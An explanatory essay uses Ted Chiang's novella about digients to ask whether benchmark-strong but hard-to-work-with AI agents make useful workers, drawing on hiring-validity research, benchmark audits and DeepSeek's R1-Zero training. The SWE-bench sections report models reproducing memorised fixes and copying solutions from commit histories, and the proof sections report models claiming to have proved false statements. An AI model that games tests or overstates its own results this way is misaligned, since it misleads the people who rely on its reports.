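# Whether an AI agent that tests well but is unpleasant to deal with could be a useful worker

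## Ted Chiang's charmless digital workers and the argument they raise

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. If someone wants a weekend in Lisbon within a set budget, an agent compares flights, fills in the forms and makes the booking, while a plain chatbot only gives advice. Developers and buyers often compare agents by benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score is real information about an agent, but it isn't enough to show that the agent would be good at a job, just as a high mark on a spelling test isn't enough to show that a pupil could work as an editor.

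A useful worker is a system whose accepted work is worth more than the money and human time spent on it. People forget to count the human time. A cheap decorator who needs the owner at home for three afternoons to repeat the same instructions can easily be worse value than an expensive one who needs only a key and a colour chart.

A system can score well on tests and still be a poor worker, and unpleasantness might be enough to make it one. A machine could be able and cheap, but so disagreeable that nobody would put up with it long enough to benefit. People work with disagreeable colleagues all the time, but they also go to some trouble to avoid them.

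The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2010) made this worry unusually specific in his novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*. It follows the owners of digients, software creatures that live in virtual worlds and start out knowing almost nothing. Companies breed them from artificial genomes and at first sell them as pets. A new digient can learn to see and move in a hothouse, an environment run so much faster than normal that a few months of experience take about a week. Learning language and social skills takes much longer because the teachers are human and can't be sped up.

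Sophonce, a later breed, is meant to learn from software instead of teachers. Its designers build an engine that favours asocial behaviour and obsessive personalities, and they discard the vast majority of the digients it generates as psychologically malformed. A tiny fraction will study happily for weeks of subjective time, at hothouse speed and with minimal supervision. Some of these beat the older Neuroblast, Origami and Fabergé breeds on maths tests after far less contact with people. (The closest current practice is training with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a person computes the training signal.) Some people speculate that Sophonce digients could become "useful workers within a matter of months", but they are so charmless that few people will give them even the limited interaction they need.

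### The argument in five steps

Chiang spends a single paragraph on all this, and a complete argument is folded up inside it:

1. The test scores show that the digients have real ability.
2. Someone could turn that ability to practical work.
3. Turning it to practical work takes some interaction with people.
4. People avoid interacting with something charmless.
5. So the ability goes unused.

The argument is forceful because step 3 assumes very little: a small shortage of goodwill is supposed to waste a large amount of talent. But steps 1 and 2 have weaknesses. In the novella, step 2 is only a conditional. The digients would be useful if someone could direct their energies toward something practical, and at that point nobody has shown that this can be done. The evidence for step 1 covers one school subject and comes from digients that survived a heavy cull and were shown off by hobbyists.

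The bigger gap lies between steps 4 and 5. Chiang writes that few people want to deal with the digients, but a few may be enough, depending on whether step 3 is about interaction with a trainer or with users. If one patient trainer can teach a digient that is then copied, it hardly matters that most people lack the patience. But if every user has to be patient every day, that lack would keep digients from being useful workers. Chiang's paragraph leaves both readings open, so anyone applying the argument to a real product has to choose between them.

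None of this is evidence about real machines. Chiang chose to make the Sophonce digients charmless, and he could just as easily have made them delightful. In Yeh's *An Interview with Ted Chiang* (2019), he describes science fiction as a way to get readers invested in the outcome of a thought experiment. Crockett's *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025) reports his related view that philosophers' thought experiments often feel like science fiction, because they need to depart from reality to bring the issue out. The novella raises a question, but the answer has to come from elsewhere. A worked-out story can still show where an argument lacks a premise, because the author has to get characters from one step to the next, and Chiang's characters keep reaching step 5 and finding a way around it.

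### Missing ability, unreachable ability

If a digient does end up idle, it may never have had the ability the job needs, and the maths tests may have measured something that had little to do with the job. Or it may have had the ability, but people could not or would not use it. An office would get the same number of translations from a translator who got top marks in the written exam but cannot follow a telephone call as from one who is excellent on the telephone but whom nobody in the office can bear to ring.

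It matters whether a worker lacks ability or is just unpleasant to deal with, because the remedies have almost nothing in common. More language lessons might help a translator who cannot follow the call, but not one whom nobody rings because of bad manners. A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to leave the worker alone and change the handling, by putting someone patient on the job or rewriting the instructions. If good work then appears, the worker had the ability all along. If it does not, the ability is probably missing, though the handling may still be wrong.

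"Charmless" could also mean a lack of either of two separate qualities, appeal and ease of working with. Appeal is whether people like dealing with the system, which depends on its tone, warmth and charm. A waiter whom regulars ask for by name has appeal, even if he forgets part of the order. Ease of working with is how little effort people need to brief, understand, steer and correct the system. A gruff mechanic can be very easy to work with and keep his customers for years. He phones before doing anything extra, says which part he replaced, and fixes the car without an argument if the noise comes back.

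Chiang has a scene that separates charm from usefulness. Ana, a former zookeeper who has raised a Neuroblast digient named Jax for years, takes him to a game world where players gather between missions. Jax sings "Mack the Knife" badly, with a dance he made up himself, and the players laugh and applaud. But one player says Jax won't be much help in the labyrinths, and offers to buy a copy if Jax ever learns to solve puzzles. The same player owns a Sophonce digient and takes it along on missions, though nobody would applaud it.

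### Charm, obsession and loyalty

That Sophonce digient is a Drayta, one of many copies of an original whose owner trained him on logic puzzles. When Jax tries to make conversation by asking what kind of puzzles he likes, Drayta can only repeat "Wanna solve puzzles" and run about in growing agitation. He is charmless, but that is a side effect of a more serious limit on him as a worker, which is that he wants to do only one thing. Maria Zheng, an owner on the digient forums, says the same of Sophonce digients in general, whether or not they are good at the one thing they want to do. A Drayta with better manners would still be no use for keeping a diary. The text doesn't make clear whether he lacks other abilities or has them but can't use them because of his obsession. One later remark suggests that he lacks them. A saleswoman for Binary Desire, a maker of sex dolls, says that the Sophonce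 digients in her trade are no better after two years of training than after two weeks.

Bryce Talbot trains Andro, a Sophonce digient, as his personal assistant and demonstrates him to VirlFriday, a company that makes appointment-management software. The executives take demonstration copies, but the copies turn out to be loyal to Talbot and won't work for anyone else unless he is present to give the orders. VirlFriday tries filtering the digient's senses so that each new owner looks and sounds like Talbot, but the disguise never works for more than a couple of hours. The executives soon have to shut down their forlorn Andros, who keep looking for the original Talbot.

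Charm has little to do with this case. If anything, Andro is too attached to a person, which is odd for a breed designed to be asocial. He is also the novella's clearest example of an ability that exists but that others can't use. Talbot had shown that the skills worked, the copies started from the same mind, and only the person giving the orders changed. VirlFriday wanted to use a filter to alter what reached the finished mind from outside while leaving the mind itself unchanged. This would have been cheap, but the filter failed.

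In the novella, a digient that scores well can still fail to get a job for three separate reasons: people dislike it, it cares about only one kind of task, or it will serve only one master. The five-step argument covers only dislike. A reader who remembers the Sophonce digients as "the clever ones nobody could stand" will tend to blame dislike in all three cases and expect a friendlier personality to fix problems it wouldn't affect.

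Charm would not even end the dislike permanently. Blue Gamma, the company behind the Neuroblast breed, believes that experience is the best teacher and relies on customers to provide it, which they will only do if the digients are charming and cute. The company therefore breeds for temperament as well as intelligence, excluding any digient that seems resentful from the next generation. It sells a hundred thousand in the first year. Then the digients grow out of infancy and become more demanding than most owners consider fun, and the owners suspend them. Blue Gamma tries a new line meant to stay docile forever, but too few customers try it, and the company closes. Charm held people's attention for a couple of years but did not reduce the effort each digient took, which is what drove them away.

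### How the characters get round step 5

In the novella, Sophonce digients do better commercially than any other breed of their time. If the five steps held, these digients would go unused.

Drayta's success is the simplest to explain. His first owner trained him with a pirated puzzle generator, which took little interaction, and then released copies to the public domain. Using him takes even less. When a Drayta becomes a nuisance in the game world, his owner points a finger, and the digient freezes, shrinks to an icon and snaps into a compartment on the owner's belt. Game companies consider major redesigns because so many players take a Drayta on missions. Stuart Gust, another owner, reports after an evening with one that he "wasn't much fun" but was definitely useful to have around. Drayta has almost no appeal, but he is easy to work with within his one task. Step 4 is true of him, but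 it doesn't make him less useful, because he needs almost none of the interaction described in step 3.

Andro takes longer. VirlFriday buys his genome and the full archive of his checkpoints, the saved states from which a digient can restart at an earlier age. It hires Talbot, who joins a team that restores the earlier Andros and retrains them. After several years Talbot gets a version that will work for anyone, and VirlFriday sells hundreds of thousands of copies. Chiang calls this the first demonstration that a digient can be profitable. A paid team did the training, so it didn't matter whether the public would have enjoyed it. The optimists were right that a Sophonce digient could become a useful worker, but they had forecast "a matter of months" and it took years.

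The remaining Neuroblast owners need money to move their digients to a newer platform, so they offer a share of any future earnings to Polytope, a company that wants to breed the next Andro. Polytope declines because it wants only Sophonce digients, whose obsessive focus is necessary if they are going to replace conventional software. The trait that makes them hard to like is therefore a large part of what the buyer is paying for. Blue Gamma had bred its digients to have a temperament owners would enjoy, while Polytope wants digients that will do the same task all day.

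Yet Polytope treats the dislike as a problem. It offers Ana a job leading its training team, with an excellent salary, three guaranteed years and a signing bonus she calls fabulous, on condition that she wear an InstantRapport patch. The patch releases a mixture of oxytocin and opioids whenever the wearer is near a particular individual. Polytope believes that trainers who feel affection get better results, and that nobody will feel affection for a Sophonce digient without drugs. So the problem in step 4 remains, but it is limited to a few employees during training, and the company manages it with wages and drugs.

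Ana doubts that the affection is needed. She thinks training is a job that a professional can do without loving the assignment, but she grants that affection helps a trainer stay patient when patience would otherwise run out. The plot never settles the matter, because Ana doesn't take the job and Chiang doesn't say how Polytope's digients turn out. He also doesn't mention Talbot having worn a patch.

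### Minds that need other minds

Chiang's own sympathies are not with the charmless workers, and his larger argument is about how minds develop. In the novella, a research institute copies many digients who can read, puts them on private islands stocked with texts and software, and runs the islands much faster than real time to see whether a civilisation develops. Every population goes feral. The digients keep up their school routines out of habit for a while, then abandon them and lose their skills. The researchers add more varied individuals, automated incentives and hardships that penalise idleness. A few populations then avoid going feral, but none makes any progress towards technology. The researchers conclude that the Origami genome lacks something. Derek, who designed the avatars at Blue Gamma and now raises two digients, thinks they have missed the obvious explanation, which is that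 a mind needs "cultivation by other minds".

Sophonce digients seem at first to refute Chiang, because they can study alone at hothouse speed without going feral. Late in the book, Ana presents Jax and his friends to Exponential Appliances, which sells household robots and spends the profits looking for superhuman intelligence. Jeremy Brauer of Exponential once owned a copy of Jax and gave up after a year, because it would take forever before the creature could do useful work. His colleague Frank Pearson objects that Exponential wants superintelligent products, and digients raised with this much personal attention will expect to be employees. Ana realizes that the company wants something impossible, because Jax's fluency, creativity and trustworthy judgement all came from the years she spent raising him. Common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to develop,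 because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". She later concludes that Sophonce digients may be content alone in a hothouse, but someone will still have to spend time with them if they are to become productive.

The phrase comes from mathematics, where a sequence is incompressible if no program much shorter than the sequence itself can generate it. Strictly, this describes length and doesn't directly concern how long anything takes. Chiang's hothouses do compress time when no human has to keep pace. Human attention can't be compressed in his world, and the thesis fits the plot rather well if it is limited to that claim. Andro became saleable after years of attention from Talbot and his team, and his genome and test results had not been enough.

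The broad reading, that only a long and loving upbringing yields a valuable worker, fits the story much worse. Jax has had the best upbringing of any digient alive and has no marketable skill. Lolly, another of the Neuroblast group, shows Brauer a program she has written, and she codes like any human beginner. People buy Exponential's own robots, which have programmed skills but no experience. Ana also reaches her conclusion just after losing a sale, and earlier in the same meeting she argued a case she did not believe.

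In *Raising an AI Teenager*, Stinson applies the thesis to real machine learning. She compares training to an old-fashioned schoolroom, where the model answers questions and gets corrected, and contrasts this with the digients' rich physical and social life. She argues that models trained this way can parrot information but can't do much. The contrast in upbringing is fair, but her example is GPT-4 writing passable philosophy papers. Her conclusion about what machines can do applies more to a question-answering program than to an agent, which acts through tools.

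Chiang is more careful about usefulness than his heroine. In Locus' interview *Ted Chiang* (2011), he says that Google and the iPhone are "almost freakishly useful" without being conscious, and that unconscious software is probably preferable to a conscious butler. He objects to stories in which the butler arrives ready-made. In an interview with Avi Solomon, reproduced in the blog post *Ted Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects," an AI Novel* (2010), he says that such stories assume two miracles, first that software is as smart as a human brain, and second that somebody has made it as useful as a butler. He thinks readers tend not to notice that the second is a separate job. He points out that it takes years to turn a person into a useful employee, and longer the more useful the employee is to be. He allows that an AI might need this process only once, because it could then be copied,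 but someone would still have to do it for the first one.

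## What a test score can tell an employer about a machine

The argument in Chiang's novella begins by treating the Sophonce digients' maths results as evidence of real ability. An employer would need to know whether the test measures what its makers say it measures, a property called construct validity. A pupil who has memorised last year's paper can get full marks on it without being able to do algebra. The employer would also want to know whether those who score well tend to do good work later. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts later performance. It can be low even when the test is sound, as it would be if an excellent algebra exam were used to predict how someone would run a nursery.

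Psychologists developed formal checks of construct validity for qualities such as personality, which nobody can verify directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), the systems inside most chatbots and agents. A careful reader can do some of the checks without data. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of the quality, and content validity if its tasks cover every important aspect of it. Other checks use data to see whether scores rise and fall with scores on tests of similar qualities, but not with scores on tests of different ones. Bean and colleagues think construct validity matters more now that models are reaching top scores on narrow tests and attention is moving to abstract abilities such as "reasoning". Researchers already disagree about whether high scores on tests of such abilities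 are a sign of intelligence.

### The evidence from hiring people

Psychologists have spent decades comparing workers' test scores with their job performance. They usually report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if scores and performance are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter published a summary, since cited by thousands of papers, that put the correlation for cognitive ability tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues pooled the evidence again in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and concluded that the correlations were considerably weaker. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares the old and new figures. Cognitive tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, behind structured interviews, which put the same planned questions to every candidate and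 now rank first despite falling from 0.51 to 0.42.

Much of that fall comes from undoing a statistical correction, and psychologists still disagree about it. If a firm hires only high scorers, its staff all have similar scores, and the link between score and performance looks weaker among them than it would among all the applicants. Researchers adjust their figures upwards to allow for this effect, called range restriction. When a firm hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores shrinks to 60% of what it was, and the correction raises the correlation by about two-thirds. But Sackett and colleagues point out that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and whose employers had almost certainly chosen them on some other basis. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread in such a group is usually more than 90% of the spread among applicants,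 so a large correction raises the correlation too much.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects that making no correction is also an assumption, and often a bad one. It cites evidence that the spread of cognitive test scores among staff is nearer 70% of the spread among applicants. At 70%, the standard formula would raise the correlation from 0.31 to about 0.42. Sackett and colleagues had already answered a similar objection. They accept that range restriction can matter among existing staff, but mainly where the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the test and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

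An employer can turn any of these figures into odds. Take two applicants at random, and suppose that scores and job performance are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes the link between them. The higher scorer is then the better worker with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

On a graph with the gap between two applicants' scores on the horizontal axis and the gap between their performances on the vertical axis, the higher scorer is the better worker in the top right and bottom left quarters. If the correlation between score and performance, r, is 0, the cloud of possible results is round and half of it lies in those two quarters. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal. Rescaling the graph to make the cloud round again tilts the axes and widens each of the two quarters by arcsin(r), which is about 18 degrees when r is 0.31. Each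 then spans 108 degrees, and together they cover 216 of the 360 degrees, so the higher scorer is the better worker about 60% of the time.

So picking the higher scorer gets the employer the better worker six times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss. At the old correlation of 0.51 the chance would be 67%, so the dispute over corrections changes it by about seven percentage points. A bigger gap between the scores is better evidence. If one applicant scores two standard deviations above the other, the chance at r = 0.31 rises to about 68%. That advantage is well worth having for a firm that hires thousands of people, but it is too small to justify certainty about any one of them.

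The figure for current jobs may be lower still. Sackett and colleagues report a newer meta-analysis by Griebe and colleagues, which covers 113 studies from this century and gives a figure of 0.23 for cognitive tests. Griebe and colleagues suspect the figure is lower because work has changed. Fewer people work in manufacturing and more people work in teams, so good performance now includes getting on with colleagues, which depends less on cognitive ability. If they are right, part of what cognitive tests don't measure in people is close to what the Sophonce digients lack.

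The methods that do best in the revised ranking are mostly specific to the job. Job knowledge tests reach 0.40, and work samples, in which the applicant does part of the job, reach 0.33. These figures are averages, and results can vary widely between settings. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the result as 0.42 "plus or minus .24" for this reason.

### Why the inference is weaker for a machine

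People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and few applicants have spent their lives preparing for a single test. A high mark in maths is therefore some evidence of a person's abilities outside maths. But a developer can train a model on enormous numbers of problems like the ones in a benchmark. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributes much of the gap between models' scores and their usefulness to this kind of training. The model's abilities can end up very uneven. Much like Drayta with his logic puzzles, DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

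Today's general models are far broader than that, but their mix of strengths is still unlike a person's. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that researchers at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT use to run models on many kinds of maths test. One is Kangaroo, a middle-school contest with many picture puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, scored 72% on Kangaroo and 78% across a set of written contests for strong high-school students. It would be very unusual for a teenager who did that well on the written contests to do worse on Kangaroo.

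*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looks for this kind of unevenness across many models. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch fills each gap with an estimate from the five models with the most similar scores. It then runs a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Each later sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and captures as much as possible of the variation that remains.

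The first component accounts for about half of the variation. All its weights are positive, and the main ones are similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that does well on one test tends to do well on the rest, and Epoch calls this component general capability.

The second component is much smaller and barely stands out from what random data would produce. Its large positive weights are all on tests in which a model acts as an agent: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33). The large negative weights are on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models highest on the component are all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.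 Among models with the same general capability, those that were better at very hard maths tended to be worse at acting as agents. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ, but someone who used maths scores to choose between equally capable models from that group would have tended to pick the worse agents.

Even so, the general component is by far the larger one, which is good evidence that test scores are informative. Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 when the two came from different categories, such as maths and coding. A buyer can therefore tell quite a lot about how a model will do on other tests from its maths score alone.

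There are some reasons to discount that figure. It relates scores on one test to scores on another, whereas the 0.31 for people relates test scores to job performance. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, as Epoch points out, and some cover models released years apart. Spelling and long jump scores would also agree closely across a group ranging from toddlers to teenagers, because older children do better at both. An employer usually has to choose between models of about the same age, whose scores on different tests may agree less. The two-component analysis also fills in missing scores using similar models, which creates some of the agreement it finds.

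A large general component also doesn't explain why models improve at everything together. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each in turn. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. But if an employer needs work that no developer has focused on, a high score would carry over to that work in the deep world and might not in the contingent one. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. A test of something models weren't trained on would be a better check, but such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what went into the training.

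### Two coding benchmarks with faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified looks much closer to a job than a maths contest does. Each of its 500 problems starts from a real issue, usually a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. These check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken, and the model has to pass them all.

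OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, even though three experts had checked each one before it was included. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test so strict that it rejected correct work. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. A further 18.8% had tests for features that the problem didn't ask for. In one case, the original project had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the problem described only one of them but was tested for all three.

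These faults affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a flawless programmer with no inside knowledge might struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, and some of them also had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentions the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes word for word, and for one problem Gemini did so when given only the ID.

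Overly strict tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, but the two errors don't cancel out. A model that already knows the name a test requires will pass a faulty problem that a better programmer would fail. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points may therefore reflect exposure to the benchmark more than skill. OpenAI still thinks the scores were a strong signal in the benchmark's early days, when models were still failing many fair problems. The company sells models that compete on this test, which is a reason for some caution, but it also helped create the Verified set, so it was criticising its own work.

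OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over the previous eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. The faults included overly strict tests, vague instructions, and prompts that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers also judged that 9.4% of tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Weak tests inflate a model's score, which would matter more to an employer than an unfairly low score.

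The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because it found that some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every past change to the code. A repaired test would still check only whether code works, and maintainers of real projects reject a good deal of working code.

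### Right answers and written proofs

Most maths benchmarks ask for a final answer, usually a number, because a program can check it reliably. But a solver can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and most mathematical work requires the reasoning too. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested in *Proof or Bluff?* whether models that rivalled top human contestants on answer-only contests could also write proofs. They gave 11 models four attempts at each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each problem, two judges with olympiad backgrounds marked every proof out of seven.

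The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. The models were generally good at algebra and arithmetic, but they failed because they skipped steps, called crucial ones "trivial", or assumed that a pattern in a few small cases always held. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that the solutions were all the even numbers, then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer, which teaches a model to look for one even when the problem has none.

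The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. For an employer this may be worse than the low marks, because a worker who can't tell good work from bad leaves all the checking to someone else. Having other models do the marking didn't help much, since some of them inflated the scores by a factor of up to 22.

Most of this is now out of date. *Proof or Bluff?* appeared in March 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, slightly above its 97% on two leading answer-only contests. The gap between answers and proofs had closed for the best model in about a year, but not for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% on answer-only contests and 47% on the USAMO, so a buyer who saw only its answers would still have overestimated its ability to write proofs.

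Models kept claiming success when they had failed, even after their proofs improved. The MathArena team alters true statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asks models to prove them. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time. Its predecessor GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% on the USAMO, passed only 38% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. An olympiad can't reveal this weakness, because the statements it asks contestants to prove are true. In research, a statement may be false, and a mathematician who can't trust a model's proofs has to spend time checking every one.

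MathArena's scores also leave out how readable a proof is. Its judges found GPT-5.4's proofs clear and well organised, while those of GLM 5, a Chinese model, often had long paragraphs that were hard to follow. Two correct proofs can get the same mark even if one takes an hour longer to check. MathArena doesn't test conversation, although people who use these models for mathematics ask follow-up questions and build on partial results. This is a problem of content validity, because the marks may measure problem-solving accurately and still cover only part of what a working mathematician needs.

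### When a good score meets a workplace

Researchers got the figure of 0.31 for people by comparing test scores with performance at work. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that AI benchmarks are rarely checked this way. They collect 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which systems did well by standard measures but disappointed in use, and attribute these results to three failures.

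Proxy displacement means treating something easy to measure as if it were the quality that matters. Programs that write code can do well on tests of whether the code runs, yet in one study nearly 40% of what GitHub's Copilot produced had security holes. Temporal collapse means mistaking performance at one moment, with the AI's help, for lasting ability. Students may finish more exercises with a chatbot but remember no more afterwards. Distributional concealment means that a good average hides bad results for some users or places. Each employer has its own customers and its own way of filing things, so the average may not describe anyone's experience there.

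One of their cases suggests that a more realistic test wouldn't fully solve the problem. The Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning system, had done well in internal validation. In use, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. But Epic's system is not generative AI, and neither are several others on the list. Mondal and Bhardwaj also set out to explain failures, so their collection can't show how often a good score is followed by good work, and it gives no estimate of r. It does show several ways that a system with a good score can fail in use.

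They also use a stricter standard than most employers would. They define utility as how much using the system changes a person's own ability to reach a goal, including what the person can do later without it. By that standard, a system that does someone's bookkeeping perfectly may have negative utility if the person forgets how to do it. An employer who only wants the books done would still call the system a useful worker, at least until someone in the office has to check them.

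## How training with little human contact raises scores, and what it leaves out

Much of the recent rise in models' maths scores comes from training with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program marks the answers without any person reading them. This training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. A pretrained model can continue a maths solution plausibly but often gets it wrong, and training with verifiable rewards makes right answers more likely.

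This only works for problems with checkable answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner. A program can't grade a letter of condolence, and it can't easily grade a proof written in ordinary prose, so the Chinese company DeepSeek left proofs out of its training problems.

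### Rewarding the better answers in a group

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a widely used version of the method, group relative policy optimisation. For each problem, it goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several answers. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, which is 1 if the final result matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't.
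3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. An update to the model makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less probable.

The strength of the push depends on a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero.

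The method reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare. If a share p of the answers is right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 3.87 when one answer in sixteen is right. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only improve a model that already succeeds sometimes.

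Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the final number is right, the update reinforces false starts and muddled sentences along with the good reasoning. The method limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes large departures from a recent copy of the model, but neither constraint depends on whether a person could follow the answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that this kind of reward can fail only if an answer passes the check without being correct, as happens when the tests for a program are too weak. For someone who has to use the answer, the reward also fails when the answer is correct but nobody can follow it.

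### R1-Zero, a model with no human demonstrations

DeepSeek used this method to make R1-Zero, the nearest real counterpart to the Sophonce digients, who studied alone. Developers normally teach a pretrained model to imitate example answers before they start giving it rewards. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. It started with the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and told it only to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separate marked sections. It rewarded the model for correct answers and, separately, for keeping to that layout. Over 10,400 training steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 problems, the model produced about 5.3 million answers.

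The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. An earlier version of the paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) quotes the older figure. The computing for this stage cost about $202,000, excluding pretraining and assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each processor.

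R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek had given the model no examples of double-checking at this stage. Presumably answers that included double-checking were right more often, so the updates made it more common.

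But the reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek thinks this happened because the pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. The final section of each response gave the answer with no explanation. These faults are unsurprising, since mixing languages did not lower a solution's reward.

DeepSeek had also made an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same pretrained model, so comparing the two shows what R1-Zero gained and lost. On AIME, R1-Zero scored 77.9% and V3 39.2%. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and V3 86.1%. Programming shows the same split. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, R1-Zero did better than about 80% of human competitors, and V3 did better than about 59%. On Aider, a code-editing test that requires edits in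 a set format, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and V3 49.6%.

Some of the loss on Aider may be due to the format. If so, R1-Zero could have written many of the edits, but not in a form its users could use. R1-Zero was hard to work with because it was hard to read and bad at following instructions, though it wasn't rude or cold as far as anyone reported.

### What it cost to make R1 readable

DeepSeek then built R1, a version meant for the public. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage, so readers can see roughly how much making the model's output readable lowered its scores. DeepSeek calls the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. CNMO is a Chinese high-school olympiad, and AlpacaEval uses another AI model to compare responses to general requests.

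| Model | What changed | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Verifiable rewards and a language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples of many kinds | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Further rewards, including preferences | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

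For Dev1, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero and had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. A model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the original pretrained model to imitate these examples. Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, but its AIME score was 19 points lower. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Dev1 also lacked the millions of attempts R1-Zero made during training, so the drop doesn't show that the conversational style hurt its math.

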